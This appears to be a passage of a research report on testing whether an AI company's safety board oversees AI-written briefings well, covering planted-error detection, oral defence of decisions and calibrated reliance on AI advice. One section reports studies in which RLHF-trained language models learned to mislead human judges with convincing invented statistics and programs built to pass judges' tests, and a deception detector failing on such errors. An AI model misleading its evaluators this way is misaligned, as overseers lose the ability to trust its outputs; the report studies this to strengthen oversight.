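It needs two proportions. The hit rate $H$ is the share of planted errors that the member marks. The false-alarm rate $F$ is the share of sound statements that the member marks. Sensitivity, written $d'$ and pronounced "d-prime", is

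$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

The function $z$ turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so $z(0.5)$ is 0, $z(0.84)$ is about 1 and $z(0.16)$ is about −1. The theory assumes that how suspicious a statement seems to the reader follows one bell curve for sound statements and another for errors, and that errors seem more suspicious on average. The two curves overlap, and $d'$ is the distance between their centres, measured in standard deviations. A reader who can't tell errors from sound statements at all has a $d'$ of zero.

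The reader marks every statement above some level of suspicion, which the theory calls the criterion. Its usual formula is

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

A positive value means that the reader is reluctant to mark statements, and a negative value means that the reader marks them freely.

Suppose two board members, Ruth and Omar, read a briefing with 10 planted errors and 10 sound statements. Ruth marks 7 of the errors and 2 of the sound statements. Omar marks 9 of the errors and 7 of the sound statements.

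$$d'_{\text{Ruth}} = z(0.7) - z(0.2) = 0.524 + 0.842 \approx 1.37$$

$$d'_{\text{Omar}} = z(0.9) - z(0.7) = 1.282 - 0.524 \approx 0.76$$

Omar catches more errors than Ruth but is worse at telling errors from sound statements. His criterion is −0.90, while Ruth's is 0.16, so he catches more because he marks almost everything. If Ruth were suspicious enough to catch nine errors too, then at her sensitivity she would mark about five sound statements, compared with Omar's seven.

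Ruth is the better reader, but a board might still prefer to have Omar check its briefings. At the same rates, in a more ordinary briefing with 2 errors among 50 statements, Ruth would mark about 11 statements and Omar about 35. Staff would have to check every marked statement. If one missed error could lead to a disastrous release, a somewhat better chance of catching it might justify the 24 extra checks. The formula for $d'$ does not include the harm from a missed error or the work of checking.

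A single reader's score is also very uncertain. With only ten statements of each kind, Ruth's and Omar's $d'$ values each have a standard error of more than 0.6, so the difference between them could easily be luck. Testers would need to show each reader roughly 90 planted errors and 90 sound statements to distinguish reliably between two readers this far apart. Comparing group averages is more realistic, for example between members who read an AI briefing and members who read a staff briefing with the same planted errors.

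Perfect scores need a correction because $z(1)$ is infinite. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) used a common correction that replaces a rate of 100% with $1 - 1/(2N)$, where $N$ is the number of statements used to calculate the rate. A member who finds all ten planted errors would count as having found 95% of them.

### Estimating the errors that nobody planted

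An AI briefing may also contain errors that nobody planted, and planted errors can help estimate how many. The idea comes from error seeding, a software testing technique that Harlan Mills of IBM described in 1972. As the article *Software Quality* explains, one member of a test team secretly inserts a known number of faults into a program, and the others look for as many faults as they can. Assuming they find the same share of real faults as of planted ones, the team can estimate how many real faults the program contains.

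Suppose the safety board finds 6 of 10 planted errors in a briefing, as well as 9 real ones that specialists then confirm. The board has found 60% of the planted errors, so the 9 real ones should also be about 60% of the total:

$$\text{real errors} \approx 9 \times \frac{10}{6} = 15$$

About six real errors would then remain. This estimate is more useful to a board than a count of the errors found, because finding nine errors could mean that the members read carefully or that the briefing was full of mistakes.

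The estimate is rough, though, because finding six out of ten planted errors is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%. That would put the number of real errors between about 10 and 34.

Planting more errors would narrow that range, but it wouldn't fix the worse problem that planted errors may be easier or harder to find than real ones. The university course notes *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy* point out that the planted errors have to be representative of the real ones. If real errors are only half as easy to find, the board has found 30% of them, and the briefing contains about 30 instead of 15. About 21 errors would then remain, while the board would believe that only six did. The accuracy of the estimate therefore depends on what makes some errors easier to find than others.

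### Plausible errors do the most damage

In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) varied the type of AI error in an experiment on reporting illegal content. Under European Union law, people can report illegal posts to online platforms but must explain why a post is illegal. The researchers built an imitation social network and asked 450 people in Germany to pick the legal provision that an illegal post violated.

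A third of the participants worked without AI. For another third, the AI suggested one provision and gave a short rationale. The rest saw arguments for and against several provisions, but the AI did not recommend one. Each participant saw two illegal posts. For participants with AI, the advice was right on one post and wrong on the other.

The wrong advice came in three forms. For a post that incited hatred against foreigners, a near-miss error might point to the law against public incitement to crime. An overbroad error might point to the law on insults, and an out-of-scope error to the law on forging data. Near-miss errors reduced accuracy the most and out-of-scope errors the least. In the researchers' statistical model, the odds of choosing the right provision were about ten times as high with an out-of-scope error as with a near miss. (The 95% confidence interval runs from about 4 to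 28, so the size of the difference is uncertain.)

The format of the advice also made a large difference:

| Format of the AI's advice | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One suggestion with a rationale | 86.7% | 46.0% |
| Arguments for and against several provisions | 82.0% | 74.0% |

When the AI was wrong, participants who saw arguments on both sides lost 8 points, compared with almost 41 for those who saw a single suggestion. They lost less even though the AI gave stronger arguments for the wrong provision than for the others. When the advice was right, participants who saw arguments on both sides took a median of 236 seconds instead of 204. They may also have been slightly less accurate, but the difference was too small for the experiment to confirm or rule out.

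This is only indirect evidence that people can detect errors, because participants chose a provision and never marked what was wrong with the advice. Someone who chose the right provision may have spotted the error or may have ignored the AI. More participants chose correctly when given arguments on both sides, but two trained raters scored their written reasons no higher than those of participants given a single suggestion or no AI.

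The result on near misses is the most useful one for someone planting errors in a briefing. A claim that the model scored 310% on a test would fool nobody. A near miss would be an earlier version's test score presented as the current model's, with a plausible sentence about why it is low. If most of the planted errors are absurd, members will get high scores, and testers will learn little about how members would handle a plausible mistake.

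### When errors are rare

Ruth and Omar's briefing was also unusual because half of its statements were wrong. Errors should be much rarer in an ordinary briefing, and people often miss things that rarely appear. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and have studied it mostly in visual search, where people look for a target in a picture. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes early experiments by Wolfe and colleagues in which participants missed 7% of targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the pictures did.

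Signal detection theory helps to explain why people miss rare targets. Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that rarity makes people much more reluctant to report a target, but has no reliable effect on their sensitivity, which is their ability to tell targets from other objects. The increase in reluctance may be partly exaggerated, because smaller studies reported larger increases and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data. The analysis found no reliable difference between novices and professionals such as radiologists and airport security officers.

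If the same happens when people read briefings, a test with many planted errors will overstate the hit rate. Ruth marked two of ten sound statements. If she came to expect few errors and marked only one sound statement in 20, her hit rate would fall from 70% to about 39%, although her ability to recognise errors (a sensitivity of 1.37) would be unchanged.

Participants in visual search experiments usually make quick judgments about letters or images, while a board member can take an hour and check a suspicious figure against the file, so the effect might be weaker in reading. It could instead be stronger, because readers who expect no errors may not bother to check.

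Airports already plant false threats to test their screeners, because real ones are rare. In threat image projection, software adds stored X-ray images of bombs, guns or knives to the X-rays of real passengers' bags. When the screener finds one, the system reveals that it was fictional. At many airports, screeners whose hit rate falls below a minimum must take further training and pass a test before they go back to work.

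Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether planted targets also help people find real ones. Students searched for rare letters, such as a T among Ls. The researchers added displays that contained a target and gave the students feedback on them. In one experiment, this raised the share of real targets found from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no reliable increase in false alarms.

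In another experiment, 160 students searched for the letters T and O. When all the planted targets were one letter, students got better at finding that letter but not the other. Eye tracking suggested that planted targets drew the students' attention to similar shapes. A board that regularly finds false figures in its briefings might similarly learn to check figures without paying more attention to omitted options. Testers should therefore plant several kinds of error and score each kind separately.

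Feedback can help or hinder the detection of rare targets. Becker and colleagues concluded that planted targets help mainly because they make targets seem more common. Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every trial was associated with even greater reluctance to report rare targets, probably because it kept confirming that there was nothing to find. Both results make sense if people report targets more readily when they believe targets are common.

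If a test warns members about planted errors, they will read more suspiciously than usual. The test will then measure how well they find errors when they are looking for them, which may be quite different from how well they find errors in ordinary reading. Testers can reduce this difference by using many briefings with few or no planted errors, but this makes the test longer, as it does when testing with rare wrong advice. Testers also have to make sure that nobody acts on a planted error. Whether they may plant errors in a live decision at all is a separate question.

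### Planted errors can look planted

A planted error is useful only if people can't recognise it by its appearance. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 professional screeners rated 600 X-ray images from their own airport, each with a planted threat. By their ratings, 24% of the images had visible flaws, such as a threat that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe. In 26%, the situation was unrealistic, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it. About a third had at least one of these problems.

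Screeners found something wrong with 65% of the images in which the software had placed a threat among loose items in a tray, but with only 8% of those in which it had placed the threat in a bag. This is probably because a cluttered bag has more places where a threat could plausibly lie.

Screeners at this airport detected 88% of the false threats on average. Riz à Porta and colleagues argue that the screeners would probably detect a smaller share of real threats, although the researchers could not measure this directly. They still consider the scores useful for comparing screeners, because people who do well on false threats also tend to do well on a separate certification test.

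The same may be true of briefings. If members find 88% of planted errors, that doesn't show they would find 88% of real ones. But if members with a staff briefing find 88% and members with an AI briefing find only 60% of the same errors, the difference is worth taking seriously.

Readers may also spot planted errors from clues in the briefing itself. A tester who edits one sentence by hand may change the style or leave a figure that no longer matches a chart two pages later. To check for this, the tester can give a few people the briefing without the file and ask them to guess which statements are wrong. They should do badly on false facts, since they have nothing to check them against. If they do well, the errors are recognisable from the text alone, and the tester should rewrite the whole passage around each one.

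### Errors from systems trained to please

Even a well-hidden planted error may be easier to find than a mistake by an AI that has learned to satisfy its readers. Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate or compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and developers then train the first model to give answers that the second rates highly. If people sometimes approve of convincing mistakes, this training can make the model's mistakes more convincing.

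Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two small language models that are now well out of date. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote computer programs. The researchers hired 35 people, who had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students, who had ten minutes to judge each program. The judges earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an output came from before or after the model was trained on human feedback.

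The training barely improved the models' accuracy, but the judges approved many more of their wrong outputs:

| Task and training signal | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, feedback on similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general user preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests in place of human ratings | 29.6% | 47.9% |

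Wen and colleagues call these approvals false positives, but in the terms used for briefings they are misses, because the judges failed to mark an error. Part of the rise could come from a change in the judges' criterion, since they also approved more outputs overall. The judges were still making an effort, as they spent slightly longer on programs written after the training (558 seconds on average, compared with 540) and ran slightly more tests on them.

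The training changed the kinds of mistakes the models made. Before it, the question-answering model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which made its errors easy to see. Afterwards, it argued more consistently, invented more convincing statistics and made subtler mistakes about causes. The programming model learned to write wrong programs that passed the few simple tests judges tended to run. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for actual correctness instead, the models misled people far less often.

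Wen and colleagues also tested an improved version of an automatic detector that looks for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. The original had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model that earlier researchers had deliberately trained to write them. The improved version did little better than guessing on the errors of Wen and colleagues' own programming model. This was a test of software, not human readers, but it shows that success with deliberate flaws does not guarantee success with accidental ones.

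These figures are not a reliable guide to how a safety board would perform today, because the judges had only a few minutes and the models were far weaker than current ones. Current models may make fewer mistakes, and changes in training may have made the remaining mistakes more or less convincing. In the newer experiments on near misses and film trivia, people also accepted plausible wrong advice, but neither experiment compared planted errors with natural ones.

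Still, the objection affects how to interpret a test score. Members who miss crude planted errors will probably miss subtler ones too, but members who find the crude ones may still miss errors that come from training for approval. Error seeding has the same bias, because it underestimates how many real errors remain when the planted ones are too easy to find.

Testers can reduce the problem by using mistakes that an AI has made, so that no one has to imitate its style or guess what kinds of mistakes it makes. They can ask the AI to write briefings on past cases, give specialists as long as they need to check every statement against the file, and leave the errors in place for board members to find. Collecting enough errors may take many briefings if the AI makes few of them.

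The specialists will also miss some errors, and testers can estimate how many by having two of them work separately. Suppose one finds 12 errors and the other finds 10, with 8 in common. The second specialist found two-thirds of the first one's errors, so if they miss errors independently, the second one's 10 errors are about two-thirds of the total, which is therefore about $12 \times 10 / 8 = 15$. Together they found 14. But both specialists are likely to miss the most persuasive errors, and if they do, the true total is higher and the test leaves out the errors that are hardest to find.

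## Can they explain and defend the decision without the AI?

A board member can find every planted error in a briefing and still be unable to explain why the corrected version supports a release. To find out whether they can explain it, someone has to take the briefing away and ask them.

*Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (Ipeirotis and Rizakos, 2026) describes the same problem in a course on managing AI products at New York University's business school. Students handed in thoughtful analyses of their own projects, but when the teachers questioned them in class, many could not explain a single decision in their work. This happened too consistently to blame on nerves, so the teachers introduced an oral exam. A board could use a similar exam.

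### Questioning a board member step by step

One or two specialists first write an answer key that lists the premises the decision depends on, what would overturn each one, and how the vote should then change. They work from the file rather than the briefing, because otherwise a member who had absorbed the AI's mistakes would get full marks for repeating them.

The evaluator then sees each member alone for about half an hour:

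1. The member hands over the briefing, any notes on it and any device that could reach the AI. They keep one page of bare figures, such as test scores and limits.
2. They state the decision they favour and its best rival, and make the strongest case they can for the rival.
3. They name the premises their decision rests on. For each one, they say what finding would overturn it and how they would vote in that case.
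4. They answer three or four what-if questions that the briefing did not cover.
5. A hostile questioner attacks their decision for ten minutes.
6. Two raters, who do not know whether the member's briefing came from an AI, score a transcript of the answers.

The page of figures keeps this from being a memory test. *A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods* (2026) describes an oral exam in which students likewise have their code in front of them when they defend it. They may use AI to write the code, but the examiner removes the explanatory comments before the defense. AI-written code usually comes with fluent comments, and a student could seem to understand the code just by reading them aloud.

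The hostile questioner attacks whichever option the member chose, so the member can't do well by guessing what the questioner wants to hear. Some objections should be sound and others bad. A member who understands the decision will concede the sound objections and reject the rest, while one who concedes all or none of them has probably not weighed them.

A comparison group reads a staff briefing on the same file and answers the same questions. The questioner should not know which briefing a member read, since they might press harder on members who had used AI. For the same reason, the evaluator removes names from the transcripts, along with phrases that reveal which briefing a member read, such as "the AI's summary pointed out".

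### Reciting the briefing and reasoning from it

Suppose two members, Ines and Paul, both favour release to all customers. Both can list the briefing's four premises, about the cyberattack score, the thoroughness of the test, the filters and the speed of withdrawal. They could do this from memory alone, so it doesn't show whether one understands the decision better than the other.

The evaluator asks them to suppose that withdrawing the model would take three weeks, with everything else unchanged. Paul replies that the company can withdraw the model within hours and that the filters add further protection. Ines says she would switch to releasing it only to vetted customers, because if something went wrong, the company could phone 200 customers and ask them to stop, which it couldn't do if everyone had access.

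Paul's answer is fluent and consistent with the briefing, but it repeats the premise he was asked to drop. Ines has worked out a consequence that was not in the briefing.

Next, the evaluator asks what they would do if the filters missed 2% of harmful requests instead of 1%. Paul says he would have to reconsider the release, but he can't say why the increase matters. Ines would still release the model, because it is too weak at cyberattacks for the extra requests to do much harm. She adds that she would change her mind if the testers had underestimated its abilities. She sees that two of the premises are connected, because the company has less need for good filters while the model is weak.

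Paul could have given a different answer from Ines and still earned full marks. He might have said that the extra 1% would mean thousands of successful scams a month, and he would not accept that for the sake of a commercial product. If the file supports his estimate, the rest is a value judgment. Raters should not mark him down for it, because they score whether the reason supports the answer.

### How far two raters agree

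A three-point scale is enough for each answer. A rater gives 0 if the answer repeats the briefing or avoids the question, 1 if it is relevant but gives no supporting reason, and 2 if it is relevant and gives a supporting reason.

In *A Tool-Invariant Framework*, the examiner scores five dimensions on a four-level scale. A student who scores too low on verification fails regardless of the total, because a good total can hide a serious gap. For a board, the equivalent minimum could be naming one premise that would change the vote and saying what the vote would become.

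*Using LLMs to support assessment of student work in higher education* (2025) lists cost and subjectivity as drawbacks of oral exams. The cost is small with seven people, whose interviews take three and a half hours in total. Having two raters is meant to reduce the subjectivity.

Suppose each rater judges 70 answers, ten from each member, as either reasoned or not. Each accepts 49 of them (70%), and the two agree on 56 (80%). That looks good, but two raters who accepted 70% of the answers at random would agree 58% of the time, since $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$:

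$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.80 - 0.58}{1 - 0.58} \approx 0.52$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The two raters achieved only about half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

Krippendorff's alpha measures the same thing for any number of raters and for graded scores. By convention, 0.80 or more counts as good agreement. Ipeirotis and Rizakos used it to check three language models that graded their oral exams. In the first group of 36 students, alpha was 0.52 when the models graded independently. After each model read the others' scores and reasons and revised its own, alpha rose to 0.86.

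Human raters would probably also agree more after a discussion, but one of them might just have given in to the other, so the evaluator should calculate agreement from the scores they gave beforehand. If agreement is low, the answer key may be too vague, and the raters can use practice transcripts to make it more specific before they score the board.

Raters can also agree and both be wrong, for example because a speaker's confidence impressed them both. Scoring from transcripts helps a little because it hides tone of voice, but lawyers will still tend to sound better than engineers. A fairer design tests each member on two cases, one with an AI briefing and one with a staff briefing. Fluent speakers gain in both conditions, so comparing each member's two scores largely cancels the advantage.

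### People think they understand until they have to explain

People tend to overrate their understanding, especially of how things work. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. Asking members how well they understand the decision would therefore be less reliable than having them explain it, though much easier.

Rozenblit and Keil showed in 2002 that people overestimate their understanding of how things work. As *Understanding, fast and shallow* explains, their participants rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as zippers and can openers, on a scale from 1 to 7. For four of the items, they then wrote a step-by-step explanation, tried to answer a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Their ratings fell after they had tried to explain. The overestimation was larger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or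 procedures such as cooking pasta, and other researchers have found it in experts too.

Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013) applied the method to public policy in *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*. They asked 198 Americans to rate their understanding of six policies, including a flat tax and sanctions on Iran, and to explain how two of them work. After the explanations, the average rating fell from 3.82 to 3.45 on a 7-point scale.

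A second experiment is more useful for writing test questions. Some participants explained how a policy works, while others listed their reasons for supporting or opposing it. Ratings fell less among those who listed reasons. People can often give a reason without knowing how the policy would work, because a reason can be a value or a feeling. An evaluator will therefore learn more by asking what the company would do, hour by hour, if an attack began tonight than by asking "Why do you favour release?"

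Fernbach and colleagues also reported that explaining a policy made people's views on it more moderate, but this finding has not replicated well. Crawford and Ruscio (2021) repeated two of the experiments with samples of 306, 405 and 343 people. People's ratings of their own understanding fell again, but none of the key effects on extremism and partisanship was statistically significant. A board member who struggles to explain a release may therefore become less confident that they understand it but still vote the same way.

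There is some dispute about what the falling ratings mean. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse knowing how to use a thing with knowing how it works. A board member who says "I understand this decision" might mean only "I know how I'm going to vote". AI could add to this confusion. In experiments published in 2015, Fisher, Goddu and Keil found that looking up explanations online led people to overrate what they knew themselves. The essay *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* cites their work and suggests that easy access to answers from an AI may have the same effect.

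An evaluator could still ask members to rate their understanding before and after the interview. The fall would show how overconfident they were, but not how much they understood. (A member who knows nothing about the decision, and is aware of it, would show no fall at all.)

### What people can explain after using AI

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known experiment on this. In it, 54 people from universities in the Boston area wrote short essays in 20 minutes. Eighteen used only ChatGPT, 18 could search the web without AI, and 18 had no tools. In the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users failed to quote a sentence from the essay they had just written, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups.

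The researchers also recorded brain activity, which drew much of the public attention. In Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*, Kosmyna herself warns against overinterpreting the work, which involved a few dozen people over a short time. In a comment on the paper, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) estimate that the design needed about 159 participants. They also point to unclear statistics and a result that the paper describes in two opposite ways.

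The small sample is a serious problem for the brain recordings and for the fourth session, which only 18 people attended. It matters less for the quotations, because a difference between 15 of 18 and 2 of 18 is very unlikely to be due to chance. But Stanković and colleagues rightly doubt that reciting one sentence shows much about learning. Someone who pastes in a paragraph can't recall its sentences because they never composed them, but they may still know the essay's argument. Kosmyna and colleagues also asked participants to summarise their arguments, which would be much closer to a test of understanding, but did not report the results, according to Stanković and colleagues.

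By the third session, only 6 of the 18 ChatGPT users failed to quote correctly, although the group was still writing with ChatGPT. Perhaps they had learned to expect the question.

Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, ran a much larger experiment that comes closer to the protocol. In late 2025, 1,174 adults in Argentina received an email from a fictional boss about a problem in a business, such as a cafeteria. They had to diagnose the problem from a report and propose a solution, and about half could use an assistant based on GPT-4.1. The assistant was then removed, and the boss, who had not yet read their reply, asked them for the root cause.

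People who had used AI explained the problem no worse than those who had worked alone. Among less educated participants, those who had used AI did slightly better on the unaided questions, by 0.17 standard deviations. More educated participants showed no reliable difference. The gain came from the open question about the root cause, not from the two multiple-choice questions about the report.

The averages hide a large difference between users. Cruces and colleagues compared people who had asked the AI for help with most of the task, according to how long they had spent on it:

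| Heavy users of the AI | Quality of the reply written with AI | Unaided follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| More time on the task | 1.88 | 0.73 |
| Less time on the task | 1.97 | 0.07 |

Scores are in standard deviations above participants who had the assistant but used it little and spent little time on the task. The boss could not have told the two groups apart by their replies. Without the AI, the gap between them was more than twice the gap between more and less educated people who had worked alone. This is good evidence that polished work is a poor indicator of understanding. It is weaker evidence that spending more time causes understanding, because people chose how long to spend, and those who took longer may already have been more conscientious. The pattern held after controlling for education, age and work experience.

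A participant could also have done well on the root-cause question by repeating the AI's diagnosis to the boss from memory, much as Paul repeated the briefing. People may do worse on new problems. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people who lost their AI assistant without warning did worse on further fraction problems, and persisted less, than people who had never had one. What-if questions are new problems too, so the findings from Argentina may overstate how well a board would answer them.

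Experiments with programmers suggest that the way people use AI affects how much they understand. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, asked 35 participants to write one program themselves and another with a chatbot, then find errors planted in both. Participants found 11% more of the errors in their own code and worked 20% faster on it. Those who relied heavily on the chatbot and engaged little with the task understood significantly less. Oertel and colleagues also describe an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which 52 developers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those with AI scored lower on a later comprehension quiz, especially if they had let the AI write the code.

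In these experiments, the people who handed over the work and moved on could explain the least. To see whether the same holds for a board, an evaluator could record how long members spend with the briefing and what they ask the AI. But most of these experiments compared AI users with people who had no help, and none used a briefing by human staff. A member who skims a staff briefing might explain the decision just as badly.

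### Scoring leaders from their speeches and papers

All these tests need the decision-maker's cooperation, which presidents and chief executives may not give. Political psychologists have a method that works from a distance. Integrative complexity is a score for how many sides of an issue a person recognises and how well they connect them. Trained coders read a speech, letter or interview paragraph by paragraph and score each one from 1 to 7. The even scores are for passages that fall in between:

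| Score | What the coder looks for | How a board member might put it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A single view | "The model passed its tests, so we should release it." |
| 3 | Two or more views, not connected | "Customers need this model. Attackers would find it useful too." |
| 5 | Views connected, for example by a trade-off | "The faster we can withdraw it, the more widely we can afford to release it." |
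| 7 | Several connections within a broader principle | "Speed, access and income all pull against each other, so we need one rule for how much risk each kind of release may carry." |

In a 1977 study, Peter Suedfeld and Philip Tetlock scored the complexity of leaders' statements from several twentieth-century international crises. The statements were less complex in the crises that ended in war than in those that governments settled peacefully. The method is useful because historians and outside researchers can apply it to people who would never sit a test.

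Integrative complexity scores the structure of an argument and not its truth, which is its main weakness as a measure of understanding. A member could earn a 5 for a trade-off between two false premises. Complex reasoning is also not always wiser. In the American debates over slavery before the Civil War, Tetlock and colleagues found more complexity among politicians who sought a compromise than among abolitionists. A simple answer to a what-if question, such as "Then I'd vote for a pause", might earn a 1 even if it is one of the best answers.

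Authorship was a problem even before language models, because leaders have long employed speechwriters. Language models make it worse because they can fill a page with trade-offs and qualifications in seconds, and the score would then measure the model's writing. Coders could safely apply the scale to transcripts of unaided answers, as a supplement to the answer key, but a rise in the complexity of a leader's published papers since they began using AI would be almost no evidence about the leader.

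### Defending a choice nobody made

Even a good unaided defence might be a rationalisation the member made up on the spot. Experiments on choice blindness show how easily people do this.

In the classic version, published in 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face they found more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked them to explain their choice. People missed most of the swaps. Many gave reasons for a choice they had not made, and some praised features that only the rejected face had, such as earrings.

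The team later found the same effect with moral views, which are less trivial than faces. People filled in a survey about moral principles and current issues, and a trick page reversed the meaning of two statements they had rated. When they read their answers aloud, a majority accepted at least one reversed statement as their own view, and many argued for the opposite of what they had marked.

A board member could therefore defend a release fluently even if they had voted for it only because the AI recommended it. This doesn't invalidate the test, which is meant to measure whether members understand what the decision depends on, not why they voted as they did. If Ines correctly says which premise would reverse her vote, she has that understanding now, whatever her original reason for voting.

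Ines may still have worked out her reasoning during the interview, after she had made up her mind. The evaluator can check this by asking members, once they have read the briefing, to write down the two premises that matter most to them and seal the note. If she defends her view with entirely different premises an hour later, she may be inventing reasons as she goes.

The evaluator can also check whether members do what they say. Suppose Paul says he would vote for a pause if the model's score were above the limit. Some weeks later, the evaluator can give him a vignette in which the score is above the limit and the other premises hold. If he votes for release, his earlier answer did not reflect his actual reasoning, unless he can explain what changed his mind. People can invent a defence for almost any choice, but it is harder to invent one that also predicts their later votes.

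### What happens when members expect to be questioned

The test may also change the thinking it is supposed to measure. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999), a review of research on how people respond to having to justify their views to others, found that whether their thinking improves depends largely on timing. People tend to think more carefully and self-critically if they learn before deciding that they will have to explain themselves. If they learn this only afterwards, they tend to defend what they have already done.

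Whether accountability improves judgment also depends on the audience. Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve it. He says the kind that helps comes before the decision and involves an audience that people respect but whose views they do not know. If they know its views, the easiest course is to adopt them. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting with advertising agency staff in which accountability sometimes led them to stress the information acceptable to the people they answered to over the most accurate information. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, also call accountability "no panacea" for intelligence analysis and recommend careful field trials.

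For the safety board, this means the chair should not ask the questions, since members usually know what the chair thinks. The evaluator should tell members about the interview when they receive the briefing, and should hold the interview before the formal vote, while members can still change their minds without embarrassment. No one should have to announce a position to colleagues before the interview.

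A member who has advance notice could spend the evening before practising answers to likely questions with an AI. *A Tool-Invariant Framework* makes a good argument that a student who practises until they can answer probing questions about their own code has gained the understanding the course was meant to teach. This holds only if the questions are hard to predict, because otherwise a member could memorise four premises and four replies. The what-if questions must therefore stay secret, and the evaluator should follow up on whatever the member says.

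Telling people about the interview in advance also makes the result less typical of ordinary meetings. Oertel and colleagues describe experiments by Grinschgl and colleagues in which people who stored information outside their heads did better on the immediate task but worse on a surprise memory test. When participants knew the test was coming, the memory loss almost vanished, even if they were required to store the information externally. A board that expects an interview might likewise read its AI briefing with unusual care, and the evaluator would then find no harm from the AI even if members normally skim their briefings.

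With vignettes, an evaluator can measure this directly by telling half of the members in advance that they will have to explain their decision and interviewing the other half without warning. If only the unwarned members explain badly after an AI briefing, members can understand the briefing but don't usually make the effort. The board could then make the interview a regular part of its meetings. If both halves explain badly, the board may need a different kind of briefing.

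## Is their reliance on the AI calibrated?

A member who can defend a release unaided may still accept or dismiss the AI's next recommendation too readily. To measure how well calibrated that reliance is, an evaluator has to know what the member would have decided without the advice.

### Two judgements instead of one

In the two-step protocol, a person studies a case and records a judgement, then sees the AI's advice and decides again. The evaluator can therefore compare each person's final decision with their own first judgement, as well as with the decisions of another group.

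Suppose the seven members of the safety board each work through 20 vignettes that ask whether a proposed release breaks the company's safety rules. The answer is always yes or no, and specialists have settled it from the file. The first judgement, the advice and the final decision can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. The board's 140 answers might look like this:

| First judgement | Advice | Final decision | What the member did | Cases |
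|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | Kept an answer that the AI shared | 70 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Abandoned an answer that the AI shared | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Held out against wrong advice | 8 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Gave in to wrong advice | 12 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Accepted a correction | 30 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Rejected a correction | 10 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Found the right answer despite the AI | 0 |
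| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Kept a mistake that the AI shared | 10 |

The evaluator can see reliance only in the 60 cases where a member's first judgement differs from the AI's advice. When the two agree, the evaluator can't tell whether the member relied on the AI or held the same view.

Schemmer and colleagues proposed two ratios in 2023 for measuring reliance on AI advice. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the right answer when their first judgement was wrong and the AI's advice was right. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep their first judgement when it was right and the advice was wrong.

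$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{30}{40} = 0.75 \qquad \text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{8}{20} = 0.40$$

The members accept three-quarters of the AI's useful corrections, but they keep only two-fifths of the right answers that it contradicts. An evaluator needs both numbers, because someone who always copied the AI would score 1 on the first and 0 on the second, and someone who always ignored it would score the reverse. On average, the two ratios add up to 1 for anyone who switches to the AI's answer without regard to whether it is right. For example, someone who switched in a random 70% of disagreements would score about 0.70 and 0.30. The board's ratios of 0.75 and 0.40 add up to 1.15, so its members are only slightly better than chance at telling good advice from bad.

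Some judgements are numbers, and people can move part of the way towards an AI's number. Weight of advice measures how far they move. Say that Ruth puts the chance that outside testers will get past the model's filters within 90 days at 30%. The AI's figure is 70%, and she moves to 60%:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final} - \text{first}}{\text{advice} - \text{first}} = \frac{60 - 30}{70 - 30} = 0.75$$

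A weight of 0 means that she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that she adopted it. If her first number matches the AI's, the weight can't be calculated. Whether she was wise to move toward the AI's number depends on how accurate she and the AI tend to be, which the weight doesn't measure.

### No agreed metric

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 peer-reviewed studies that measured whether people rely on AI appropriately. Twenty of them used a protocol with two or more steps, but the 22 studies differed in what they calculated. Ten took an older approach that uses only the advice and the final decision, ten used Schemmer's ratios or something close to them, and two used a third scheme.

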